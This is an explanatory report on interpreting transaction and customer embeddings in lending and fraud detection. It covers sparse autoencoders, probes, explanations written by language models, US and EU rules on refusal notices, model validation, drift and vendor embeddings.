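A probe can find only the features that somebody has labeled. If an embedding reflects that a customer has started paying for a parent's care, a probe will reveal it only if the analyst has labels for it. A sparse autoencoder works without labels by rewriting each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The analyst then works out what each direction stands for by looking at the customers whose embeddings contain the most of it.

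### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The first computes a list of activations from the embedding z:

u = ReLU(Wz + b)

W and b are learned weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the embedding by adding up learned directions, each in proportion to its activation:

ẑ = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + uₙdₙ

There are usually several times as many directions as the embedding has numbers. Training minimises the average over customers of

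L = ‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero so that only a few directions describe each customer. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise tiny activations combined with very long directions would make the penalty ineffective. A direction together with its activation is a learned feature.

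In the lending example, a sparse autoencoder might learn four features. The applicant's embedding is (1.5, 0.5), and the scoring head is s = 2z1 + z2:

| Learned feature | Direction | Applicant's activation | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many overdrafts | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Few overdrafts | (−0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| Irregular salary | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Regular salary | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |

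Two active features rebuild her embedding exactly, and because the head is linear, their contributions add up to her score of 3.5. (In practice the penalty also shrinks the active features a little. With λ = 0.1, each activation would be 0.05 lower.)

Training might not find these four directions. If both inputs are independent and normally distributed, the embeddings form a round cloud, and rotating all four directions together gives the same average loss. The method works only if most customers show just a few of the possible patterns, which makes the directions of those patterns stand out.

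The penalty can also favour directions that combine patterns. The applicant's two activations add up to 2.0, but a single direction pointing at her embedding, (0.95, 0.32), would need an activation of only 1.58. If many customers resembled her, training might produce a direction for them. Her whole score would then come from one feature, "many overdrafts and an irregular salary", even though the encoder and the head had not changed. The features are therefore one compact description of the embeddings, and a different λ or number of directions can produce another.

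### Naming a feature and testing the name

To name a feature, a person or a language model compares records that activate it strongly with records that don't activate it, and describes the difference. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a paper from Amazon, gave a language model ten shoppers who strongly activated a feature and ten who didn't activate it. The model returned a name such as "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers", a one-sentence description and a confidence score. The embeddings recorded only which categories people bought from and how often, so the instructions forbade names that mentioned brands or prices.

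A feature's name is a hypothesis, and the analyst should test it on new records. The analyst can, for example, give a second person or model the name and a mixture of records, without the activations, and ask them to predict which records activate the feature.

A name that is too broad can still score well if the inactive records used to test it are chosen at random. Suppose a feature activates only for customers who pay rent to one student residence, and the analyst names it "students". Among 10,000 customers, 500 are students and 100 of those live in the residence. A judge who relies on the name would correctly classify all the active customers and 96% of randomly chosen inactive ones, even though only 20% of students activate the feature. Using students who live elsewhere as the inactive records would expose the mistake.

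A feature may also track how active people are rather than what they do. The Amazon researchers found features in film-rating data that reflected how many films people had watched. They identified these by comparing the viewers who activated each feature most strongly with other viewers who had watched a similar number of films. If the two groups had the same tastes, the feature measured only the number of films watched. A transaction encoder could easily have similar features for the number of payments, and the same check would work.

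### Why an averaged embedding is a sum of behaviour patterns

Sparse autoencoders became popular for interpreting language models, and it isn't obvious that they should work on customer embeddings. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* argues that they should if the embedding is an average.

Suppose that there are K patterns of behaviour, such as commuting or caring for a baby, and that each event in a customer's history comes from one of them. Pattern k supplies a share uₖ of her events. The encoder turns each event into a vector separately and averages the vectors. If dₖ is the average vector for events from pattern k, then the expected embedding is

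z ≈ u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + u_K d_K

A customer with 70% commuting events and 30% baby events therefore has an embedding close to 0.7 times the commuting direction plus 0.3 times the baby direction. This sum has the same form as the decoder's, and it is sparse if each customer follows only a few patterns. The approximation is better for long histories, because random variation averages out over more events.

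The result is only approximate for transformers, even those that average their final vectors, because they mix information between events. The argument doesn't apply if the encoder takes the embedding from a single position, such as the last event. The Amazon researchers conjecture that similar structure would still emerge in that case, but they didn't test this. The argument also fails for max-pooling, which TRACK uses to detect money laundering, because the largest value in a history is not a weighted average of its patterns.

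### Recovering known patterns from synthetic shoppers

To test whether the method recovers patterns that are actually in the data, the Amazon researchers invented 75 patterns, such as "dog lover" and "new parent". They gave each of 100,000 synthetic shoppers between two and six patterns and had a language model write matching purchase histories, in which 5–20% of orders were noise. They then trained a transformer on the purchases, averaged its final vectors into 256-number embeddings, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 300 features on those embeddings.

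| Method | Patterns recovered | Alignment with true shares | Median correlation per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 97% | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Sparse autoencoder, similar features merged | 95% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Independent component analysis | 59% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| K-means | 52% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Principal component analysis | 0% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Linear regression on the true shares (ceiling) | – | 0.78 | – |

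Independent component analysis looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent. K-means divides customers into clusters, and each activation is a customer's similarity to a cluster's centre. Principal component analysis uses perpendicular directions, so it can't match overlapping patterns.

The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 patterns. A pattern counted as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the true one, an angle of up to 46 degrees. This threshold is lenient, although two random directions in 256 dimensions would almost never be that close. Alignment is a stricter test because it compares each shopper's estimated mixture with the true one. The autoencoder's alignment was 0.58, about three quarters of the ceiling of 0.78 reached by a linear model trained with the true shares as labels.

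The correlation is low (0.28) largely because of feature splitting, where several learned features each capture part of one pattern. One might activate for some dog lovers and another for the rest, so neither tracks the pattern well alone. Merging features with similar directions raised the correlation to 0.54 but slightly worsened the other two measures. Merging can also combine distinct but related patterns, because their directions can be similar. With real customers, nobody knows the true patterns, so an analyst can't check the merged features against them.

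These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. The researchers generated the histories from a mixture of patterns and shuffled the order of purchases before training the transformer. In a bank account, order carries information, since an overdraft just before payday means something different from one just after it.

### Searching purchases and film ratings

On real data, the Amazon researchers tested the names by using them to search for people. A language model read a query, such as new parents, and picked out the features whose names seemed relevant. The system then ranked customers by their activations on those features. The table gives the lift, which is how many times more of the right people appear at the top of the ranking than in a random selection:

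| Search | Sparse autoencoder | Independent component analysis | K-means | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six purchase categories | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.85 | 1.39 |
| Two life events | 5.30 | 4.75 | 4.29 | 2.13 |
| 32 film audiences, first transformer | 2.53 | 1.99 | 2.16 | 1.64 |
| 32 film audiences, second transformer | 2.38 | 2.08 | 2.41 | 1.64 |

The first two rows use 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 US consumers. Their embeddings came from a linear compression of purchase counts, which fits the theory well. The consumers reported the life events, becoming a parent and moving home, in a survey. The text method compares the query with the names of the categories or films in each person's history, without using learned features.

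The autoencoder's advantage depends partly on which language model names the features. When a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, renamed the features from one training run, the autoencoder's lead over independent component analysis on life events fell from 0.32 to about 0.03. The embeddings and learned features were the same, so the original lead came partly from how the first model worded and rated the names.

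On the film ratings, the autoencoder and k-means were nearly tied, and neither difference in lift was statistically significant. The autoencoder had broader coverage, giving a nonzero score to 98% of the right viewers, compared with 81–85% for k-means. Its features also overlapped less. For fans of *Jurassic Park*, the five most characteristic k-means features were all kinds of comedy, while the autoencoder's covered five themes. But one of those themes was "1990s low-quality mainstream comedy", which is an odd label for fans of that film.

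The film test may be circular, because the language model saw summaries of viewers' histories when naming features, and film titles also determined the right answers. The researchers therefore searched for 14 self-reported demographic groups. The autoencoder's ROC-AUC was 0.58 and 0.60 for the two transformers, compared with 0.54 for the text method. This suggests that the features contain information beyond film titles, though the signal is weak.

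The study uses purchases and film ratings, which mostly show what people like, while a lender's encoder also processes salaries, debts and failed payments. The study also doesn't test whether any downstream model uses the features. To find out, a lender would have to change or remove a feature and rerun the scoring head, as with a probe's direction. It should also run the head on the rebuilt embedding ẑ and compare the scores with those from the original embedding, because the head may depend on something the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

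### Sparse autoencoders for language models in finance

In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) applied a public sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features to Google's Gemma-2-9B language model as it processed financial text. Most of the features have nothing to do with finance, so they reversed the usual naming procedure. They listed 46 topics, such as leverage and monetary policy, and had a language model write texts about each one. They then assigned features to the topics whose texts activated them most strongly and selectively, which left 7,278 features. This produces useful labels quickly, but it can't reveal topics that nobody listed, and finding those is the main advantage of working without labels.

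They checked the labels by increasing the activations of one topic's features while asking the model for three financial concepts. Increasing the "derivatives" features produced words such as "option" and "straddle". This shows that the features can influence what the model writes, which is stronger evidence for the labels than their plausibility alone.

They also increased a single "risk aversion" feature while the model chose between a share fund and US Treasuries, and the probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly. Instructing the model to be more risk-averse caused sudden jumps instead. It also changed unrelated topics, the largest by about half as much as risk aversion. The instruction even led the model to choose a project worth $7 million over an equally risky one worth $12 million. But the public label for the chosen feature is "avoidance and caution in various contexts", which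 is much broader than an investor's attitude to risk.

Chen and colleagues predicted share returns from overnight news. A portfolio based on the autoencoder's 7,278 features had a Sharpe ratio (average return relative to its volatility) of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for one based on the model's ordinary embeddings. Accuracy at predicting whether a share would rise or fall was 51.45% with the features and 50.90% with the embeddings. The embeddings came from the final layer, while the autoencoder appears to use an earlier one, so the choice of layer could explain some of the gain. With only 50 features, the Sharpe ratio was 3.84, but the researchers chose those 50 using averages over all the training periods, so the selection for early years used later data.

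*SAE-FiRE* (Zhang, Liu and Du, 2025) predicted whether companies would beat or miss analysts' earnings forecasts, using transcripts of earnings calls from 2012 to 2014. It summed each feature's activations over the whole transcript, kept the 1,500 most useful features and fitted a logistic regression. The regression's ROC-AUC was 0.657, compared with 0.628 and 0.634 for two classifiers trained on the language model's final vector.

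That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder. Its features covered every token in the transcript and came from a middle layer, while the other classifiers used only the last token's vector from the last layer. Autoencoders on an earlier and a later layer gave ROC-AUCs of 0.632 and 0.635, no real improvement on the ordinary classifiers. A fairer test would sum or average the model's ordinary vectors from the same middle layer. The names of the top features also don't explain the predictions well. One is "references to urban environments and their characteristics", which has no clear connection to next quarter's earnings.

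Tatsat and Shater (2025), of Barclays, gave several small demonstrations in *Beyond the Black Box*. In one, they increased a feature related to credit risk while a small Gemma model rated the sentiment of financial sentences. The number of sentences correctly rated "very positive" rose from 654 to 953. They don't report the effect of increasing an unrelated feature, so changing the feature might simply have made the model more likely to give extreme ratings.

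Another demonstration measured the share of active features in a loan decision's text that were related to bias. It was 36–41% for three sentences with biased wording, such as one blaming "female entrepreneurs" for defaults, and 25–28% for two neutral ones. Five sentences are too few to show how often such a system would be wrong. The high figures for the neutral sentences suggest that many of the "bias" features respond to ordinary lending language.

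All three studies use text, for which public autoencoders and labels already exist. A bank would have to train its own autoencoder on its transaction embeddings and use customers' histories to name the features.

### Random baselines, ordinary probes and unreliable names

A sparse autoencoder will produce features from almost any data, and a language model can usually name them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions were random. On language models, when the autoencoders had many more directions than dimensions, the random versions could match the trained ones. If random directions do as well on a test, passing it is not evidence that training found the features the model uses.

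*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* addresses this using synthetic shoppers. The researchers compressed the shoppers' embeddings to between 16 and 128 dimensions and trained a version of the autoencoder whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. With 300 features, this constrained version did about as well as the ordinary autoencoder only when the embeddings were very short, with up to 19 times as many features as dimensions. The autoencoders for the purchase and film data had only four times as many features as dimensions, so the researchers left the random baseline out of those experiments.

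This is a reasonable defence for data like the synthetic shoppers, which were designed to have sparse patterns. It is unclear whether real customers have them too, so the random baseline would have been most informative on real customer data. A lender can run it by training a second autoencoder with fixed random directions, naming its features in the same way and testing the names on the same new customers. If the random features do equally well, the lender shouldn't treat the original names as a description of the encoder.

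A naming model's confidence is no substitute for testing a name on new records. The Amazon researchers discarded features when the model's confidence was below 0.6, which removed about a third of the autoencoder's film features but only a tenth of those from k-means. Llama's confidence was nearly always about 0.92, so the same rule removed nothing. A successful search is also weak evidence for any one name, because the ranking combines many features and can still work when several are bad.

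When labels exist, an ordinary probe is hard to beat. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on language models under difficult conditions, such as scarce data, rare classes and wrong labels. Adding autoencoder features did not consistently improve on ordinary methods. When a probe had to combine many tokens, simple alternatives could match the apparent benefit of autoencoders, which is another reason to doubt the gain in SAE-FiRE.

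This matters less if the aim is to discover features that nobody has thought of. An analyst who finds a feature that seems to represent paying for a parent's care can check a few hundred customers' histories by hand, label them and train a probe. The usual controls still apply, and the analyst can test the new label on customers whose data weren't used to find the feature.

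## Limits of these explanations in lending and payments

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on who will use it. A refused applicant needs the true, specific reasons for that decision. A model validator, who reviews a bank's models independently of their developers, needs evidence that a model is sound and stable. A fraud analyst needs a lead to check and can drop it if it is wrong.

| Method | Refused applicant | Model validator | Fraud analyst |
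|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing the score to raw inputs | Can supply reasons, after grouping and testing | Shows which data drives the scores, but not how scores respond to changes | Points to transactions worth checking |
| Probes | Cannot supply a reason on their own | Show what information the embedding holds | Can help sort cases |
| Features named without labels | Cannot supply a reason on their own | May reveal patterns nobody thought to test for | Can suggest new patterns to look for |

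### What lenders must tell applicants

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender to give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, closing an account or worsening its terms. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires the lender to disclose the "key factors" that lowered an applicant's credit score, if the lender relied on that score to refuse credit or charge more.

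FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes how lenders apply these rules. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, drew up the framework with Citibank, Fifth Third, JPMorgan Chase and Synchrony, so it reflects what large banks consider workable. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must include a principal reason even if the applicant can't change it, and "insufficient credit score" is too vague. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and regulators discourage listing more than four or five reasons.

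Neither statute prescribes a method for finding the principal reasons. Regulatory guidance allows a lender to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed, and the choice can change which reasons are principal. In the lending example, the risk score is 2.2x1 − 0.4x2, where x1 is overdrafts and x2 is salary regularity. Suppose a second applicant has average overdrafts and a very irregular salary, (0, −2), and that applicants who only just passed average (−0.5, 0.5).

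| Comparison group | From overdrafts | From salary regularity |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0 | 0.8 |
| Those who only just passed | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Overdrafts are the main reason in one row and not a reason in the other. Both are legitimate, but the lender should choose one in advance and apply it to everyone.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to give more explicit guidance on complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm to excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against picking reasons from the official sample form if those weren't the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation, but the statutes and their regulations still require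 specific and accurate reasons.

The CFPB has also changed its position on disparate impact, which is liability for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient business justification. In November 2025 it proposed a rule under which ECOA would no longer cover such practices. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in its summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), that the agency adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

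The National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), lists three major changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. Lenders also still have grounds to test embeddings for protected characteristics, because ECOA still prohibits treating applicants differently based on those characteristics, and FinRegLab notes that some state laws also cover disparate impact.

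The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that EU data protection law entitles such a customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. If the company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

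The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in their impossibility theorems that attributions can't reliably show this, so a lender would have to change the data and rerun the whole pipeline.

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage data quality, document the system and make its output clear enough for lenders to interpret. Lenders must assign people to oversee the system. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The high-risk duties were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI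 Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

### Turning thousands of events into a few reasons

A probe's label is not a reason for a decision, even if the probe is good. The student probe in the earlier example was right about only 28% of the customers it flagged, so a lender that wrote "student" on their notices would usually be wrong. Even when the label is right, the score may not depend on it. The names given to sparse autoencoder features have the same weakness, because they describe the customers who activate a feature most strongly, and a particular applicant may be very different from them.

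Attribution starts from the applicant's own score and record, so it can at least produce candidates for the principal reasons. FinRegLab rules out taking those reasons from a surrogate model fitted to the scores.

The attributions then need grouping. FinRegLab gives an example in which an applicant's four largest attributions are all for late payments on bank or store cards over the past 30 or 90 days. A notice listing all four would repeat the same reason four times. Grouped, they contribute 0.7 and take up one reason, which leaves room on the notice for high credit utilisation (0.2), large unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

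Grouping matters even more with raw transactions, because each one may contribute almost nothing. Suppose an applicant's history raises her risk score by 1.4 relative to approved applicants:

| Events | Number | Contribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling payments | 60 | +0.02 | +1.2 |
| Overdrafts | 3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Missed loan payment | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Grocery payments | 150 | −0.006 | −0.9 |

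If the lender ranks single events, the missed loan payment comes first and gambling isn't listed. If it groups events by type, gambling comes first. If it combines gambling and groceries as "card spending", the two partly cancel out to a total of 0.3, and the largest reason for the refusal drops to last place. The lender could produce almost any order this way, so it should choose the groups before looking at individual cases and avoid groups whose members push the score in opposite directions.

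The wording also has to match what the model responds to. "Too many gambling payments" would be false if the encoder reacted to the time of night the payments were made. FinRegLab notes that both very low and very high credit use can indicate risk, so "credit use too high" is wrong for some of the applicants whose credit use counted against them. The rules don't require a lender to say whether a value was too high or too low, so it can leave that out or check it for each applicant.

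FinRegLab describes a test of the reasons a lender lists on a refusal notice. The lender takes a refused applicant, replaces all the values behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant, and scores her again. Her score should improve and the reason should fall in rank. The lender repeats this with several strong applicants, then does the same for reasons left off the notice. If replacing the values behind one of those improves her score more, the notice probably listed the wrong reasons. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test is imperfect, because the same risk can show up in several related variables.

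When a model uses an embedding, the lender has to replace inputs in the raw history and rerun the whole pipeline. Replacing 60 gambling payments with another customer's payments may also produce an unrealistic history, so the lender needs to check a surprising result before changing the reasons it gives.

### When a language model writes the explanation

Some developers propose having a language model turn the attributions into a prose explanation. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system like this and audited one of its explanations. They trained an ensemble of four boosted-tree models and a neural network on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They averaged attributions from SHAP and LIME and passed the four largest to Phi-2, a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The system used no transaction embedding, so every input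 was an ordinary column that already had a name.

In the audited case, an applicant earning $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the ensemble predicted a 94% probability of default. The loan amount had by far the largest attribution, +0.33, but the written explanation never mentioned it. Although the explanation read well, three of its four checkable claims got the direction of the effect wrong. It correctly listed housing status as a reason for the high risk, but it also listed business purpose, income and age, which had lowered the predicted risk, with attributions of −0.07, −0.06 and −0.01.

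One case can't show how often this happens, as Pratama and Tseng say. Phi-2 is also weak by current standards, and it wrote five sentences when instructed to write two or three. Its task was to explain the attributions, but the prompt also included the applicant's full profile, which is presumably where the remark about age came from. A stronger model with a cleaner prompt might do much better.

Pratama and Tseng partly blame unstable attributions. Across 100 applicants, the attribution for income had its more common sign only 53% of the time, which they compare to a coin flip. But a feature with a completely stable effect would look the same. In the lending example, each extra unit of overdrafts adds 2.2 to the score, yet the attribution for overdrafts is positive for the half of customers with above-average overdrafts and negative for the other half. A better test of stability would be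 to recompute one applicant's attributions several times with different samples and see whether the sign changes.

Their proposed remedy doesn't depend on that diagnosis. Before sending a text, the lender checks that:

- every factor it names was among those supplied
- every stated direction matches the sign of the attribution
- the largest factor appears

This text fails all three checks. When a text fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. Since US law only requires the lender to state its reasons, it may be simpler to use the template for everyone. The checks compare the text only with the attributions, so they can't catch an attribution that is wrong.

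An explanation can also be faithful to the model and still leave out the events behind a score. In this ensemble, a past default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs, while the loan grade ranked second. Pratama and Tseng point out that the grade reflects credit history. A notice that named the grade would describe the model correctly without telling the applicant about the default behind the grade. Embeddings can hide far more, as when a report on the scoring head attributed 30% of a score to overdrafts that were responsible for 96% of it.

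### What a model validator needs

US banking agencies replaced their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) supersedes SR 11-7, from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, but supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

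Under the guidance, validation includes assessing whether a model's design is sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. For models with little theory behind them, the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. This gives attributions and probes a recognised but modest role. Average attributions can reveal that scores depend heavily on a field that shouldn't matter, such as a code the bank fills in only after a default. Probes can show that the embedding has lost important information, such as income. Neither shows that the model will behave sensibly when conditions change.

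For that, the validator needs data from later periods and tests that alter the inputs. Pratama and Tseng's ensemble had a ROC-AUC of 0.95, but slightly perturbing its inputs, with a strength of 0.01, moved the predicted probability of default by 7.8 percentage points on average and by 33 at most. A validator should worry about that even if the attributions look reasonable. FinRegLab reports that some banks also require a traditional model as a benchmark, so validators can judge whether the extra complexity is worthwhile.

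Under the guidance, banks should consider risk in aggregate, including when several models rely on the same data or methods. If one encoder supplies embeddings for credit, fraud and marketing, a fault in it affects all three. The guidance also calls for additional analysis when a bank uses a model beyond its original purpose. A probe that satisfied the validator of a marketing model doesn't show that the embedding is suitable for lending.

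The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", but include other AI models. Neither the guidance nor the OCC's bulletin specifies whether transaction foundation models are excluded. A bank could argue that the guidance covers PRAGMA because PRAGMA outputs an embedding, not new content. That argument is harder to make for the encoders that Nubank and Visa train to predict the next transaction, because developers also train generative language models to predict the next item in a sequence. It is harder still for Visa's VRLLM, which began as a generative language model. But the bank uses all of these models to produce scores, and a logistic regression or set of boosted trees that turns embeddings into a credit score is an ordinary quantitative model.

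This may make little practical difference, because the agencies still expect a bank to decide on suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. They also plan to request information on banks' use of AI, which might lead to a clearer answer.

### Retraining and drift

When a bank retrains its encoder, the coordinates can change even if the scores don't. Suppose the new version of the toy encoder outputs the same two numbers in the opposite order. The lender refits the head, so its weights change from (2, 1) to (1, 2), and every applicant gets the same score as before. But if the analyst keeps using the old probe for salary regularity, −0.6z1 + 0.8z2, it now computes

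0.28x1 − 0.96x2

This has a correlation of −0.96 with salary regularity. The applicant with (1.5, −0.5) has a somewhat irregular salary, but the old probe gives her a value of +0.9, which would make her salary look unusually regular. The software would report no error because the new embedding still has two numbers.

After retraining the encoder, the analyst has to refit every probe, direction and erasure. The analyst also has to retrain any sparse autoencoder, then name and test its features again. A fixed set of labelled histories makes this easier, since the analyst can run them through each new encoder and compare the probes' performance.

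As a possible shortcut, the analyst can encode the same customers with both encoder versions and fit a matrix A that predicts the new embeddings from the old ones. If the fit is nearly perfect on customers not used to fit A, the analyst can multiply covariance patterns by A and probe weights by the transpose of its inverse. In the example, this gives the correct probe weights, (0.8, −0.6). If the fit is poor, the new encoder represents customers differently, and the old directions may have no counterpart. The bank should also keep old encoders and their probes, because an applicant may dispute a decision based on an earlier version.

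Customer behaviour can change while the encoder stays the same. Banks often monitor each input with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of customers in each range of values now, pᵢ, with the share when the bank developed the model, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

FinRegLab notes that when a model has many inputs, the index flags inputs that hardly affect the score and can miss changes in how inputs combine. For example, suppose overdrafts and salary regularity were independent when the lender built its model but now have a correlation of −0.6. If each input's distribution is unchanged, the index stays at zero for both. But if the lender refuses everyone with a score above 3.5, the refusal rate rises from 5.9% to 7.8%, because more people now have both overdrafts and an irregular salary.

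Monitoring each of the embedding's coordinates separately would detect this change in the toy model, because the variance of z1 rises from 1.0 to 1.58. This is partly luck, since the same monitoring would miss the change if the encoder's coordinates were simply x1 and x2. It is safer to monitor the correlations between coordinates as well.

Neither check shows what has changed for customers, so some banks also track how often each reason appears on their refusal notices. If "irregular salary" rises from 5% of notices to 15%, the bank can look for a cause, such as a new marketing campaign or an employer that has changed its payday. The bank should also retest its probes on newly labelled customers, since a feature's direction can stop predicting that feature even when the distribution of embeddings looks much the same.

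### Embeddings bought from a vendor

A bank that buys embeddings may not know which data went into them. If a vendor's encoder uses payments at other banks, the lender can't see the events that lowered an applicant's score, so it can't name them. The applicant can't correct a mistake in data she doesn't know about. The FCRA imposes additional disclosure duties when a lender refuses credit based on information from third parties.

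FinRegLab stresses that banks using a vendor's model remain responsible for the notices and for validation, though vendors vary widely in how much they disclose. The Federal Reserve recognises that banks may not receive the code or underlying data, but its guidance still describes it as sound practice to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance.

A lender that has only the embeddings can fit probes using its own labels, monitor drift and test how much the embedding improves the score. But it cannot give reasons for an individual refusal unless the vendor also provides at least one of two services. The vendor can accept the attributions for the embedding's coordinates and pass them back to named inputs, using the method of Chen, Lundberg and Lee. Or it can encode altered histories on request, so that the lender can remove certain events and see how the score changes.

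The contract should also require a list of the input fields, advance notice of retraining and continued access to old versions. A lender that can't get these terms would do better to keep the embedding out of credit decisions, however much it improves the ranking of applicants.

### Leads for fraud analysts

A fraud analyst can tolerate explanations that would be unacceptable on a refusal notice, because she checks them before anyone acts. If TRACK's top-ranked transaction turns out to be innocent, as it did for 16% of the suspicious accounts on one network of banks, she loses a few minutes and checks the next one. A named feature such as "many small transfers to new accounts" can also help her, even if the name fits only some of the customers who activate it.

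The most informative test is whether explanations help analysts. A bank could attach them to a random half of its alerts, then compare how long analysts take and how often they reach the right decision. The test should include some plausible but wrong explanations, because an explanation that sounds certain may discourage an analyst from looking elsewhere. FinRegLab notes that banks refit fraud models more often than credit models to keep up with criminals, so they will also need to update the probes and feature names for fraud models more often.

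An explanation of a fraud alert has to meet a higher standard if the alert leads to a decision about credit. If a lender refuses a loan because of a fraud score, the applicant may be entitled to the principal reasons, and an unchecked explanation isn't good enough to supply them.

### Limiting the inputs to each learned feature

Lenders can avoid some of these problems by constraining the model before training. FinRegLab describes lenders that restrict how many inputs can feed each learned feature in a neural network. They may also limit the number of layers or require the score to move in only one direction as an input rises.

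For example, a network restricted to two inputs per feature might learn max(0, x1 − x2), which is positive only when overdrafts are high relative to salary regularity. It equals 2.0 for the applicant with (1.5, −0.5). A validator can inspect this feature completely, because ten levels per input give only 100 combinations to plot, compared with 10⁶⁰ for a feature that draws on 60 inputs. The lender can name the feature after its two inputs and check that it makes sense before anyone applies for a loan. The name comes from the model's structure, so it doesn't depend on a probe or a language model's uncertain label.

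The limit of two inputs per feature has to hold across the whole network. If each layer combines pairs of features from the layer before, a second-layer feature can depend on four inputs and a sixth-layer feature on 64. Even a single layer can be hard to read, because 60 inputs form 1,770 possible pairs and the same input may appear in dozens of them. FinRegLab cautions that models described as inherently interpretable can still involve complex mathematics and need careful validation.

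Constraints can also reduce accuracy, whereas explaining a model afterwards leaves its predictions unchanged. A rule that more credit always means more risk would miss people who are risky because they have hardly any credit history. A model limited to interactions between pairs of features would have difficulty detecting a fraud that stands out only when a new device, a new payee, an unusual hour and a large amount coincide. FinRegLab doesn't quantify how much accuracy lenders lose.

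For transaction data, the bigger drawback is that the inputs must already be meaningful columns. Limiting a feature to two inputs doesn't help if those inputs are two of the thousands of tokens in a customer's history. Somebody has to compute summaries such as overdraft counts and salary regularity first, and anything they leave out is lost. That loss might not have affected fraud detection at NICE Actimize, where adding an embedding to 30 expert features brought no improvement. But it would have greatly reduced performance in the credit-abuse study by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, where learning from raw events roughly doubled PR-AUC with boosted trees.

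A lender can find out which case it is in by training both kinds of model on the same applicants and comparing their accuracy on data from a later period. It then has to decide how large a gain in accuracy would justify the extra work of explaining the embedding. FinRegLab reports that banks differ on this.
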